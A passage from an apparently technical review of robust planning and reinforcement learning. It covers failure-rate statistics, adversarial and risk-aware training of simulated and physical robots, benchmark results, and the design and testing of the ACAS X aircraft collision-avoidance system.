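| 59 | 5% | 6 hours |
| 299 | 1% | 30 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 300 hours |

One failure would raise these limits. The formula also assumes that the runs are a random sample of deployment conditions. The 45 real runs per model in the Habitat study covered only 15 routes, and repeating a route does little to reveal a fault that occurs on other kinds of routes.

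### Finding rare failures with fewer runs

One way to test a policy is to search deliberately for failures. An optimisation program runs the policy in simulation, measures how close it comes to failing, and keeps adjusting the simulated disturbances to bring it closer. Aviation researchers have stress-tested collision-avoidance logic this way. The search can find a dangerous sequence of events that random testing would almost never produce, but it doesn't show how often that sequence occurs.

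Importance sampling can estimate how often a policy fails when failures are rare. Suppose a severe gust occurs once in 1,000 runs and makes the policy fail 20 per cent of the time, and the policy never fails otherwise. The true failure rate is 0.02 per cent, so 10,000 ordinary simulated runs would produce about two failures. If the tester puts a gust in half of the runs, about 100 of every 1,000 runs fail. Gusts are now 500 times too common, so each failure counts as 1/500 of a failure, and the estimate is (100/500)/1,000 = 0.02 per cent. Ordinary sampling would need more than half a million runs to be as precise as these 1,000.

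The accuracy of the estimated failure rate depends on how realistically the simulator models gusts. If the gusts that cause failures occur in one of every 1,000 simulated runs but one of every 100 real runs, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate, and more simulated runs won't reveal the error. For a worst-case planner, the tester should also add disturbances from outside the planner's uncertainty set, since the planner has already searched within that set.

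A small number of real runs can correct a simulator's average. The tester runs the policy in the same conditions in both places, measures the simulator's average error, and applies it to a much larger set of simulated runs:

corrected estimate = simulated average over all conditions + (real average − simulated average) over the paired runs.

If a policy succeeds in 70 per cent of 10,000 simulated runs, and in the 45 paired runs it succeeds 36 times in simulation and 30 times in reality, the corrected estimate of its real success rate is 70 + (66.7 − 80) = 56.7 per cent. Statisticians call this method a control variate. The gain in precision depends on how well the simulator predicts the outcomes of individual runs. If the correlation between paired outcomes is 0.8, scaling the correction optimally makes the estimate from 45 real runs as precise as one from about 125 real runs without the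 correction. At a correlation of 0.3, the equivalent is only 49 runs.

This correlation differs from the one that Kadian and colleagues and the later robot studies report, which compares the averages of different policies. A simulator can rank policies well and still be bad at predicting which runs will fail. The correction also does little for rare failures. By the same calculation as before, if simulator and robot agree in all 15 paired runs, they may still disagree in up to 18 per cent of runs in general.

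### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have reported scores for the same worst-case planner in both a gridworld and a deployed system. The robot studies compare learned policies, none of which was chosen for its worst-case value, so the studies' correlations are at best indirect evidence about worst-case planners.

The missing study need not be large if its aim is to compare planners. Suppose the nominal planner succeeds in 60 per cent of real runs and the worst-case planner in 72 per cent. About 240 runs of each would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Adding domain randomisation as a third method would bring the total to 720 runs. At six minutes each, these would take 72 hours, less than twice as long as the real trials in the Habitat study. Checking the worst-case planner's guarantee would take much longer.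 If the guarantee were a success rate of at least 70 per cent and the true rate were 72, showing with the same reliability that the planner met the guarantee would take about 3,100 runs of that planner alone.

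## Simulated control tasks and physical robots

In the earlier gridworlds, the planner could work out a worst case for every state, but robots have far too many states for that. The policy for a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, receives 123 numbers describing its state at every step. Dividing the range of each number into just two parts would give 2¹²³ cells, or about 10³⁷, and robust value iteration would need a worst-case calculation for each. Researchers therefore use a neural network as the policy and replace the exact search for the worst model with a method that needs less computation.

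### Substitutes for the exact minimum

One substitute is a learned adversary. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, a second neural network pushes the robot during training. Its reward is highest when the robot's return is lowest, and a limit on its force takes the place of the uncertainty set. For a simulated one-legged hopper, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, set the limit at 5 newtons on the foot. Training alternates between two steps:

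1. The robot's policy learns for a while against the current adversary.
2. The adversary learns for a while against the current policy, trying out pushes that lower its return.

Other methods use an adversary that falsifies the robot's sensor readings instead of pushing it.

If P_a is the disturbance that the adversary has learned, then

min over models P in the set of R(π, P) ≤ R(π, P_a).

An exact planner calculates the worst-case score over a set of models, which is a guarantee if the true model is in the set. Training against an adversary gives only the score against that adversary, which can be much higher than the worst case if the adversary fails to find the worst disturbance. For example, a robot that scores 90 undisturbed and 70 against its adversary may still score 20 against a push from behind that the adversary never applied.

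Sampling models at random has the same weakness. Suppose six properties, such as mass and friction, vary independently and uniformly, and a robot falls only when all six are in the worst tenth of their ranges. A random draw has a one-in-a-million chance of producing that combination. A planner that draws 1,000 models and protects against the worst of them has a 99.9 per cent chance of missing it. A tail-risk objective, which concentrates on the worst share of training episodes, can't account for the combination either if it never occurs in training.

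An adversary used in training can miss serious weaknesses, as the Go program KataGo shows. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so its opponent improved as it did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although human amateurs could beat the adversary. KataGo's developers then added positions from this kind of attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary that won 91 per cent of its games against the defended version. They also tried repeated rounds of attack and defence, much as in RARL, and a different network design, but newly trained adversaries beat those versions too.

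### Twenty algorithms under changed physics

Researchers used to test most robust methods on tasks and disturbances of their own choosing, so published scores were hard to compare. Zouitine and colleagues (2024) compared four robust algorithms on the continuous-control tasks in their benchmark, RRLS, mainly by changing the physics. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) has more than 60 tasks, with disturbances to the agent's observations, actions and environment. One of its adversaries is a language model that receives the task, the current state and the reward, and generates a false state for the agent to observe. Gu, Shi and colleagues found that existing algorithms often did badly on hard tasks even when only one part of the system was disturbed.

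RobustRLlib is a larger effort of the same kind. It contains 23 algorithms: six standard, 15 robust, and two robust methods that also limit a safety cost. Chen and colleagues tested them only in simulation, under 273 disturbance settings.

Their main comparison covers 20 of the algorithms and 220 of the settings, in four levels of severity. For the walking and hopping robots, the mildest level changes gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10 per cent, and the most severe by 40 per cent. The researchers trained each algorithm five times and ran each policy for 20 episodes per setting. On most tasks, a score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert or reference policy.

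The robust methods led the standard ones by an average of 10.3 points at the mildest level and 5.1 points at the most severe level, where both groups scored lower.

In the earlier gridworlds, protection usually helped most when conditions were bad. Here its advantage shrinks as conditions worsen, probably partly because the harsher tests go beyond what the methods were trained for. For example, DR-SAC, which combines domain randomisation with the standard learning algorithm SAC, was trained on the walking and hopping robots with changes of up to 10 per cent. Only the mildest test level was within that range.

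The 10.3 and 5.1 points also overstate what the robust part of each method contributes, because some methods build on stronger standard algorithms than others. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared methods with the standard algorithms they were built on. In the table, online methods learn by interacting with a simulator, and offline methods from a fixed set of recorded data. The brackets give 95 per cent intervals.

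| How the method seeks robustness | Lead over the six standard algorithms | Lead over its own base algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Online, by changing the learning rule | 9.5 | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) |
| Online, by disturbing the training environment | 9.6 | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) |
| Offline, by changing the learning rule | 2.9 | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) |
| Offline, by changing the training data | 7.6 | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) |
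| Offline, by generating possible futures | 9.8 | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) |

An engineer who adds a robust method to an existing online learner should therefore expect a gain of about 6 points rather than 10. For an offline learner, the gain may be close to zero. Two of the offline figures in the last column each come from a single method, because the other methods had no matching base algorithm.

Even the online figures may overstate the benefit of adversarial training. Two of the three methods behind the 5.5, ATLA and ATLA-SA, train against an adversary that falsifies observations. Both trained for about five million steps, as in their developers' own tests, while their base algorithm, PPO, trained for two million. ATLA-SA also has a memory of the last 100 steps, which could help it infer a hidden disturbance even without adversarial training.

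Chen and colleagues score each method by its average result across the benchmark's settings, which is much closer to the objective of domain randomisation than to a worst-case value. A method that accepted slightly lower results in most settings to avoid a disaster in one could therefore rank low. Of the 220 settings, 212 change physical properties such as gravity, friction, wind or motor strength, and the other eight tamper with the agent's actions, so the ranking mostly reflects performance under changed physics.

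Chen and colleagues also tested 16 of the methods under one kind of disturbance at a time, using 44 settings based on the one-legged hopper. They found that the disturbance a method is meant to handle doesn't reliably predict where it performs well. Among the online methods, ATLA-SA, which is designed for false observations, did best under both disturbed observations and disturbed actions. DR-SAC did best under changed physics, as intended, and also under delay, although its hopper training varied only gravity, body shape and motor strength.

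When the physics changed, DR-SAC outperformed RARL, which trains against a learned adversary. This counts somewhat against worst-case methods, since they are designed for such changes, but one simulated robot is weak evidence about rankings elsewhere.

### Combined disturbances and delay

Deployed robots usually face several disturbances at once. Chen and colleagues took two combinations of disturbances from earlier robot projects and tested the strongest online method, ATLA-SA, and the strongest offline one, RORL, under them. Both methods scored less than half of what they had scored without disturbances, and each combination lowered scores more than any single disturbance in it did.

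The combination for the hopper is fairly moderate. It varies the masses of the robot's parts from 0.81 to 1.17 times normal and its motor strength from 0.84 to 1.14 times normal. It also changes the friction, adds motor noise and occasional pushes, and delays each action by one or two control steps. The combination for a robot arm that pushes an object is much harsher, with part masses from 0.03 to 32 times normal. A poor score under those conditions is unsurprising, so the hopper's result is more worrying for deployment.

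Changed physics lowered the score most on both tasks. On the hopper, delay had the second-largest effect, lowering the score by about two-thirds by itself. One control step lasts 8 milliseconds, so the delay in this combination is only 8 to 16 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues explain that a late action makes a balancing robot fall, rather than just move more slowly. On the arm, moving the goal had the second-largest effect, lowering the score by about a quarter.

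Longer delays also made the simulated G1 humanoid fall. When actions arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late, the two policies with the highest scores elsewhere stayed up for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes. Logs from a real two-armed robot in the same study showed a delay of 83 milliseconds. That robot fits a battery into a computer mouse and doesn't have to balance, so the same delay is probably less dangerous for it. All the measured losses in performance come from simulation.

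The size of a disturbance was a poor guide to how much it reduced performance. Chen and colleagues tested the robot-arm model π0.5 on a simulated version of the battery task. The strongest blur changed the images by only 13 per cent but cut performance to a third of normal. Changing the brightness altered the images seven times as much but barely reduced performance. If a planner defined its uncertainty set by the size of the change to the image, a set large enough to include the brightness change would also include far more blur than was needed to ruin performance.

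### A tail-risk objective on a real quadruped

Physical tests of cautious training are much rarer than simulated ones. Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, tested three policies on a Unitree Go2, a dog-sized four-legged robot. They controlled each policy's caution through its conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. If 19 of 20 episodes return 100 and one returns 0, the average is 95, but the CVaR is 80 at α = 0.25 and 0 at α = 0.05.

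CVaR is related to worst-case planning. It equals the lowest average return that an adversary could cause by changing how often each training episode occurs, if it could multiply an episode's probability by at most 1/α. At α = 0.05, bad episodes can become up to 20 times as common. The adversary can't add a kind of episode that never occurred in training. Unlike the adversary in worst-case planning, it can make unlucky random outcomes more common, as well as unfavorable physics.

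Zeng and Dixit maximise the average return, rather than the CVaR itself, while trying to keep the CVaR above a floor that they raise as the policy improves. The floor tracks the return at the upper edge of the worst share α, which is never below the average within that share (the CVaR). Training therefore keeps pushing up the worst returns, but the finished policy is not guaranteed to meet the floor.

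Zeng and Dixit trained the policies on simulated flat ground, with varied sensor noise and joint settings. They then compared five levels of caution with PPO, their risk-neutral baseline, under eight unfamiliar simulated conditions. With a 50-millisecond delay or drifting speed measurements, the most cautious policy (α = 0.05) had nearly twice PPO's average return. It also did best on rough ground and under random pushes. PPO did best on a 20-degree slope and under varied joint settings, and α = 0.25 did best in the remaining two conditions.

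The real robot was tested on flat ground, a ramp, and turf with soft 11-centimetre cones hidden beneath it. A run on the turf succeeded if the robot stayed on its feet for 80 seconds while following commands.

| Ground | Measure | Most cautious (α = 0.05) | Moderately cautious (α = 0.25) | Risk-neutral (PPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Success | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Flat | Reward per second | 1.05 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
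| Ramp | Success | 55% | 70% | 30% |
| Ramp | Reward per second | 0.95 | 1.32 | 1.18 |
| Grass | Success | 85% | 60% | 55% |
| Grass | Average time before failure | 77.0 s | 59.2 s | 64.2 s |
| Grass | Reward per second | 1.01 | 1.14 | 1.09 |

No policy was best in all conditions. PPO was fastest on flat ground but tended to lose its balance after unexpected contact. The most cautious policy took short steps and failed to climb the ramp in 30 per cent of runs, a milder form of the failure seen in the Mars rover that never moved towards its goal.

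The number of runs is unclear. Zeng and Dixit report 15 experiments for each policy on each kind of ground, but a success rate of 85 per cent would then mean 12.75 successful runs. All the reported success rates are possible with 20 runs. Even with 20 runs, if two policies were equally reliable, a difference as large as the one on grass (85 against 55 per cent) would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time. For the difference on the ramp (70 against 30 per cent), the figure is about 3 per cent, so the advantage of moderate caution over PPO on the ramp is better supported than the advantage of strong caution on grass.

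The simulated rankings only partly carried over to the physical robot. The most cautious policy did best on simulated rough ground and also had the highest success rate on real grass. But PPO, which had the highest return of the three policies on the simulated slope, failed most often on the real ramp. The two slopes weren't identical, since the robot could drift off the sides of the real ramp.

Zeng and Dixit also tested a program that chose the robot's level of caution. It tried each policy for short stretches, tracked the rewards, and increasingly used the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of its reward. After about two minutes, it settled on PPO on flat ground and the moderately cautious policy on the ramp. On grass, it ruled out the most cautious policy, which survived best, and divided its choices between the other two.

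The program ruled that policy out because it compared rewards over short stretches, which don't include the reward a robot loses by falling early in a long run. Multiplying the average reward per second on grass by the average time before failure gives a rough total per run of 78 for the most cautious policy, 67 for the moderately cautious one and 70 for PPO. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that their selection method doesn't account for the risk of failure or favour a safer policy that earns less.

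A motion-capture system measured the robot's speed throughout the real trials. The researchers added noise to the measurements, but the robot never had to estimate its speed from its own sensors alone. As in the Habitat trials, the extra equipment revealed some of the state that would be hidden from a robot outside the laboratory.

### High scores and broken safety limits

A policy can complete its task while damaging the robot. In another RobustRLlib test, a simulated Franka arm had to open a drawer under 14 conditions outside the ranges used in training, such as unusual friction or delayed actions. The best performer, a policy trained with a method called SPiDR, succeeded in 99.6 per cent of episodes, and a policy trained with domain randomisation matched it. But the domain randomisation policy exceeded the budget for pushing joints towards their limits in every episode, while the SPiDR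 policy stayed within it in 84 per cent of episodes.

The domain-randomised policy had received no penalty for straining its joints, so its failure to protect them is not surprising. The result shows that a policy can score well on its task and still have a serious fault. It isn't a fair test of whether domain randomisation can teach a robot to respect a limit, because that would require training both methods with the same limit.

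SPiDR's developers made that comparison, in simulation and on two physical robots. The method comes from As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, and its name is short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization". Both policies in their comparison maximise average reward while keeping an average safety cost within a budget. SPiDR adds a penalty for actions whose results are uncertain:

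1. At each step, several copies of the simulator with different physical settings predict the next state.
2. The program measures how much the predictions disagree, by adding up the variance of each part of the state.
3. It multiplies this disagreement by a weight λ and adds the result to the safety cost.

Suppose three simulators predict that a car in a gentle turn will end up 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 metres from a wall, a sample variance of 0.01. For a sharp turn they predict 1.6, 2.1 and 2.6 metres, a variance of 0.25. The average prediction is 2.1 metres for both turns, but with λ = 2 the gentle turn adds 0.02 to the cost and the sharp turn adds 0.5. The policy therefore learns to avoid sharp turns unless the added cost fits within the budget.

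SPiDR is therefore pessimistic about safety but not about reward. It doesn't search for the single worst simulator, and it needs no adversary.

In their proof, As and colleagues show that the real safety cost is at most the average simulated cost plus a term for the distance between the simulated and real physics. If the penalty is at least as large as that term, a policy that stays within its budget in simulation also does so in reality. The real distance is unknown, so SPiDR uses the disagreement between simulators instead. This works only if the real system is close to the mixture of simulators. If every simulator leaves out tyre slip, for example, their predictions can match and still be wrong. The closeness assumption serves the same purpose as assuming that the true model is in the uncertainty set.

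The physical tests used a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, an older relative of the Go2.

| | Race car | Unitree Go1 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reach a goal past three obstacles | Follow commands for speed and turning |
| Safety cost | Collisions, especially fast ones, and leaving the arena | Steps in which a joint enters the outer quarter of its range |
| Real trials per policy | 5 | 10 |
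| Domain randomisation | Within budget in simulation, far over it in reality | Within budget in simulation, far over it in reality |
| SPiDR | Within budget in both | Within budget in both |

The extra caution did little to reduce reward. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward between simulation and reality. On the car, SPiDR earned more than domain randomisation even in ordinary conditions, because it drove more slowly, while the domain-randomised car often overshot the goal.

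These trials are the clearest hardware evidence that pessimistic training can keep a robot within a safety limit that average-case training breaks. But the researchers chose λ partly on the real robots, starting with a large value and lowering it until the real cost came close to the budget. They argue that a large enough starting value makes even the first real run safe. Still, the finished policy benefited from real-world information that a purely simulated method doesn't have.

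As and colleagues also tried simpler ways of making domain randomisation safer. On the real car, they trained with a smaller budget and then with a budget of zero. Both reduced the cost, but neither brought it within the original limit. In simulation, they widened the range of the throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the policy still broke the limit, so in that test adding variety to the training simulators could not replace a penalty on uncertain actions.

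The drawer result supports the same conclusion as these trials, but it isn't fully independent of them, since Laixi Shi is an author of both SPiDR and RobustRLlib. SPiDR limits the average cost, so a policy can meet its target while some episodes go over the budget, as 16 per cent of the drawer episodes did.

A comparison of SPiDR with RAMU, another robust method with a safety limit, tests more directly whether simulated rankings predict real ones. RAMU randomly alters the next states its simulator predicts and gives extra weight to bad outcomes. On four simulated tasks from the benchmark of Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, the two methods performed about equally well. On the real Go1, the robot completed every trial without falling when it used SPiDR, but with RAMU it followed its commands in 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest.

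Another simulated test came closer to the real result. The policies trained on a simplified model of the race car, then drove a more detailed version with tyre forces and motor dynamics. SPiDR clearly outperformed RAMU and was the only method to stay within its safety budget. The four benchmark tasks had changed properties such as friction or pole length but kept the same basic physics. This suggests that a test that adds physics missing from the training simulator predicts real rankings better than one that only changes the simulator's settings, though the evidence compares only two methods and the real robot had legs rather than wheels.

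RAMU was trained in a single nominal simulator without domain randomisation, so its poor result on the Go1 isn't good evidence against worst-case training. As and colleagues think this setup may be why it failed, and they leave combining RAMU with domain randomisation to future work.

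## Small models used in aviation, hospitals and patrols

A handful of numbers can describe two aircraft on a collision course, whereas a legged robot has too many states for exact planning. Engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory solved the collision-avoidance problem on a grid, and the resulting system, ACAS X, stores the solution as a table that an aircraft can carry. Hospital researchers and security agencies have planned with even smaller models. Only some of these planners optimise for the worst case.

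### Two aircraft on a grid

Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It projects both flight paths forward in straight lines and applies many hand-written rules. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how this approach failed over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. TCAS instructed one crew to climb, but the pilot followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. The other aircraft was descending on TCAS's advice, and the rules didn't allow TCAS to reverse that advice. The two aircraft collided.

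*Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) discusses worst-case systems, which alert whenever any possible manoeuvre would lead to a near collision. These systems can alert far too often. Pilots then comply less, and needless manoeuvres can bring an aircraft close to a third one. ACAS X minimises expected cost under a probabilistic model, so it is a nominal planner with a detailed model rather than a worst-case planner.

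The first version in the 2011 work describes an encounter with five variables:

| Variable | Values on the grid |
|---|---|
| Intruder's altitude relative to the aircraft carrying the system | 21, from −1,000 to 1,000 feet |
| Own vertical speed | 21, from −2,500 to 2,500 feet per minute |
| Intruder's vertical speed | 21, over the same range |
| Time until the aircraft are closest horizontally | 41, from 0 to 40 seconds |
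| Current advice, and how soon the pilot will act on it | 23 |

Multiplying these gives 8.7 million states. Each second, the system can give no advice or advise the pilot to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. It can later reverse the advice or strengthen it to 2,500 feet per minute. The model assumes that the pilot starts to respond to the first advice after exactly five seconds and to later advice after three. Otherwise, both aircraft's vertical speeds change at random.

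A near collision carries a penalty of 1 and a first alert a penalty of 0.01, so an alert is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a near collision by more than about one percentage point. The penalty is 0.01 for reversing the advice and 0.009 for strengthening it. Each second without an alert brings a reward of 0.0001.

Dynamic programming then works backwards from the moment when the aircraft are closest:

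1. At time zero, a state costs 1 if the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically, and otherwise 0.
2. For each state one second earlier, and for each piece of advice, the program averages the costs of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. It then adds the cost of the advice itself.
3. It records these costs in the table, uses the lowest one as the cost of the state, and moves back another second.

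Most predicted positions fall between grid points, so the program divides each position's probability among the surrounding points. For example, it treats an intruder predicted to be 130 feet above as having a 70 per cent chance of being at 100 feet and a 30 per cent chance of being at 200 feet. The whole calculation took less than a minute on one processor core and produced a 263-megabyte table. In one simulated encounter, the table gave an expected penalty of 0.012 for descending, 0.013 for staying silent and 0.020 for climbing, so the system advised the pilot to descend.

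Real sensors are noisy, so the system estimates the probability of each possible state, as in a POMDP, and uses those probabilities to average the table's costs. Suppose the readings indicate a 70 per cent chance that the aircraft will pass safely and a 30 per cent chance that they won't. If the cost of staying silent is 0.001 in the safe state and 0.08 in the unsafe one, the average is 0.025. If the cost of an alert is 0.012 in the safe state and 0.02 in the unsafe one, the average is 0.014, so the system alerts. A system that used only the most likely state would stay silent, because silence has the lower cost when the aircraft will pass safely.

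This shortcut assumes all uncertainty will disappear after one second, so it places no value on actions that would reveal more about the state. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos note that it tends to fail on problems where such actions matter. This weakness is probably minor here, since climbing or descending does little to improve a radar reading.

The five variables leave out turns, so the researchers calculated horizontal motion separately. They computed the probability of each possible time until the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally, then used these probabilities to average the costs from the vertical table. The two tables together take up 500 megabytes, while a single table for the full problem would need more than a terabyte. The separation is valid only if vertical advice doesn't affect how either aircraft turns.

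### Planning with the wrong model

In a million simulated head-on encounters, a planner based on ordinary dynamic programming had three near collisions, while TCAS had 169 and alerted 44 per cent more often. But the simulation used the same model of random motion as the planner, much as the gridworld tests varied the quantity that each planner was designed to guard against.

*Robustness of optimized collision avoidance logic to modeling errors* (2010) warns that an inaccurate model could leave a deployed system vulnerable. To test this, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos first varied the size of the aircraft's random accelerations. The collision avoidance logic was optimized for a standard deviation of 8 feet per second squared, and they tested it at values from 0 to 15. Near-collisions became more frequent when accelerations were larger than assumed, but the logic still outperformed TCAS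 across the whole range.

They then used a different kind of model, built from nine months of radar data, in which airspeed, turns and climbs depend on one another. This test also included a true worst-case planner, which used robust value iteration with a rectangular set. For every state and action, it computed the expected cost under three levels of random acceleration (4, 6 and 8 feet per second squared) and used the highest.

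| Planner | Cost of an alert | Near collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | – | 113 | 92.9% |
| Ordinary dynamic programming | 0.01 | 8.75 | 93.2% |
| Robust dynamic programming | 0.01 | 2.95 | 96.3% |
| Robust dynamic programming | 0.10 | 29.0 | 83.1% |

With the same penalty for alerting, the robust planner had about a third as many near collisions as the ordinary one. But it also alerted more often, and an engineer could make the ordinary planner do the same by lowering the penalty. The two approaches can be compared at the same alert rate by mixing two robust versions, with the more cautious one used in a random 77 per cent of encounters and the less cautious one in the rest. This mixture would alert in 93.2 per cent of encounters, as the ordinary planner does, and would have 9.1 near collisions per 10,000, slightly more than the ordinary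 planner's 8.75.

These figures therefore don't show that worst-case planning gives a better trade-off between safety and alerts. A robust planner with an intermediate alert cost might do better than the mixture, but the published table doesn't include one. The figures do show that both kinds of planner, built on a very simple model, still outperformed TCAS in a much more detailed one. The worst-case guarantee doesn't explain this success, because it covers only the models in the robust planner's set, and the radar-based model wasn't one of them.

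### Pilots who respond late

The fixed five-second response was one of the simplest parts of the model. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, 2011) replaces this fixed delay with a one-in-six chance that the pilot starts to respond in each second. The average delay is still five seconds, but 16 per cent of pilots take ten seconds or longer.

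The researchers used two versions of this model, which differ in what the pilot does when the advice changes. In the "forgetful" version, he stops following the old advice at once, even if he hasn't started following the new advice. In the "persistent" version, he keeps following the old advice until he responds to the new advice. The researchers made a plan for each kind of pilot and tested every plan with all three kinds, using half a million radar-based encounters.

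The table gives near collisions per 100,000 encounters.

| Planned for | Tested with fixed delay | Tested with forgetful pilots | Tested with persistent pilots | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | 5.8 | 14.0 | 9.3 | 11.5% |
| Forgetful pilots | 5.9 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 12.9% |
| Persistent pilots | 7.3 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 13.0% |
| TCAS | 11.3 | 26.9 | 20.6 | 47.5% |

The fixed-delay plan did as well as any other with the pilots it was designed for. Its near-collision rate was 142 per cent higher with forgetful pilots and 61 per cent higher with persistent ones, so a designer who tested it only with a fixed delay would have missed this. The plan for forgetful pilots did nearly as well in all three tests. The standard errors average about 10 per cent of the estimates, so its slightly worse result with fixed delays could easily be chance.

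The improvement came from modelling variation in pilots, without any worst-case calculation. The plan for forgetful pilots scores best whether the finished plans are judged by their worst column or by the average of the three columns. The ranking against TCAS was the same for all the plans and all the pilots.

### What a finer grid changed

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked the system's design after defining the study's tasks with the ACAS X team. They didn't have access to the current version, so they rebuilt the simplified published one. They calculated the probability of a near collision from every starting state instead of relying on simulation alone.

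When the researchers kept the published costs but doubled the number of intervals for altitude and vertical speed, the new plan had a significantly higher chance of a near collision and far fewer alerts. They had expected the finer grid to make the planner safer. The calculation was not at fault, since the new plan had a better expected score. More precise information allowed the planner to issue fewer alerts, and at those costs this outweighed the extra near collisions. The costs had balanced alerts against near collisions acceptably only with the coarse grid.

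The researchers then searched for new penalties for each grid and found plans that were safer at a similar alert rate. P is the calculated probability of a near collision, per 10,000 encounters.

| Planner's grid | P, checked on a medium grid | Alert score, medium grid | P, checked on a fine grid | Alert score, fine grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.85 | 0.6310 | 2.90 | 0.6245 |
| Medium, with new costs | 4.19 | 0.6306 | 2.31 | 0.6308 |

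The safety ranking was the same on both checking grids, but the new plan looked slightly better on alerts on the medium grid and slightly worse on the fine grid. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou therefore advise designers to compare plans in simulation before choosing one. When they simulated the original plan in continuous space, the near-collision rate was about 2.5 per 10,000, roughly half the figure from the medium grid. Coarse grids overstated the risk in their tests, probably because dividing each position among neighbouring grid points adds spread that real aircraft don't have.

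The same analysis shows how much the risk of a near collision depends on how pilots respond. From the most dangerous starting state, the chance was 6.92 in 10,000. If the pilot always responded immediately, the highest chance was 2.3 in 100 million, about 30,000 times lower. Making the grid finer could not reduce the risk nearly as much.

It also showed that the system sometimes advised a climb, cancelled it, and a second later advised a descent. A direct reversal carries a penalty of 0.01, and so does a new alert, but cancelling first earns the small reward for a second without an alert. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou suggest that this loophole may explain the behaviour. The case resembles that of the simulated robots that slid along walls, except that the flaw here was in the penalties and rewards rather than the physics.

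### Searching for near collisions

Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues stress-tested an official ACAS X prototype in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015), without using the prototype's internal calculations. A tree search chose the random numbers that controlled the pilots' intended manoeuvres. The search received a penalty for unlikely events and a larger one, based on how far apart the aircraft had stayed, for each simulation that ended without a near collision. It therefore looked for the most likely route to a near collision.

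It found near collisions in 18 per cent of the two-aircraft encounters and 25 per cent of the three-aircraft ones. These figures are the search's success rate, not the rate of near collisions in flight.

Several of the two-aircraft failures began when the aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second delay. By the time he started to climb, he was below the other aircraft, and too little time remained for a reversal. Other failures involved fast turns, sudden vertical acceleration, or a pilot who was moving strongly against the advice when he received it. Nearly all of them had more than one cause.

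The three-aircraft encounters exposed a different kind of problem, which was conflicting advice. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs while the other descends, and with three aircraft these paired messages can conflict. In one case all three received the same target climb rate, and following it brought them together horizontally without separating them vertically. The developers already knew of this fault, which no number of two-aircraft tests could have revealed.

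Lee and colleagues assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always complied after a fixed delay, so their search couldn't find failures caused by pilots responding late, which dominated the 2014 analysis. Stroeve, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, criticizes the field more broadly for considering sensor errors and variation in pilots' responses only to a limited extent in validation studies.

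### How much of the benefit remained

Over five years, Lincoln Laboratory and its partners compared successive versions of the new system with TCAS in increasingly realistic tests.

| Test | Near collisions compared with TCAS |
|---|---|
| Head-on encounters from the planner's own model, 2011 | 98% fewer |
| Radar-based encounters, 2011 | 92% fewer |
| Radar-based encounters with three kinds of pilot, 2011 | 36 to 73% fewer |
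| Prototype after tuning for normal operations, 2012 | 47% fewer |
| Later prototype, both aircraft equipped, 2015 | 65% fewer |

The new system had fewer near collisions every time, but the 98 per cent figure poorly predicted the size of the benefit. Some of the decline in benefit reflects changes to the system, which the 2012 team also tuned to avoid unnecessary alerts. The absolute risk varied even more than the comparison between systems. TCAS's risk ratio (the chance of a near collision with the system divided by the chance without it) was 0.0896 in 2012 and 0.008 in 2015.

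The 2012 article by Kochenderfer and colleagues also reports a case where the ranking changed. For aircraft that pass each other with a planned vertical separation of 500 feet, the prototype issued 56 per cent fewer alerts than TCAS. On approaches to parallel runways, it issued 2,783 more alerts than TCAS, an increase of more than a third. The planner's model had no information about the pilots' intentions, so two aircraft lining up for separate runways looked like two aircraft that might turn into each other. In later simulations, a mode tuned for parallel runways was safer than TCAS and issued fewer alerts.

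Computer-generated logic raised a certification problem that hand-written rules don't have. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010) point out in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* that an engineer may not be able to understand such logic by reading it, so the safety community would also need confidence in the method that produced it. RTCA, the American body that writes technical standards for aircraft equipment, published a standard for the airliner version of ACAS X in 2018. Manufacturers can build to that standard, but it doesn't record how the system performs in service.

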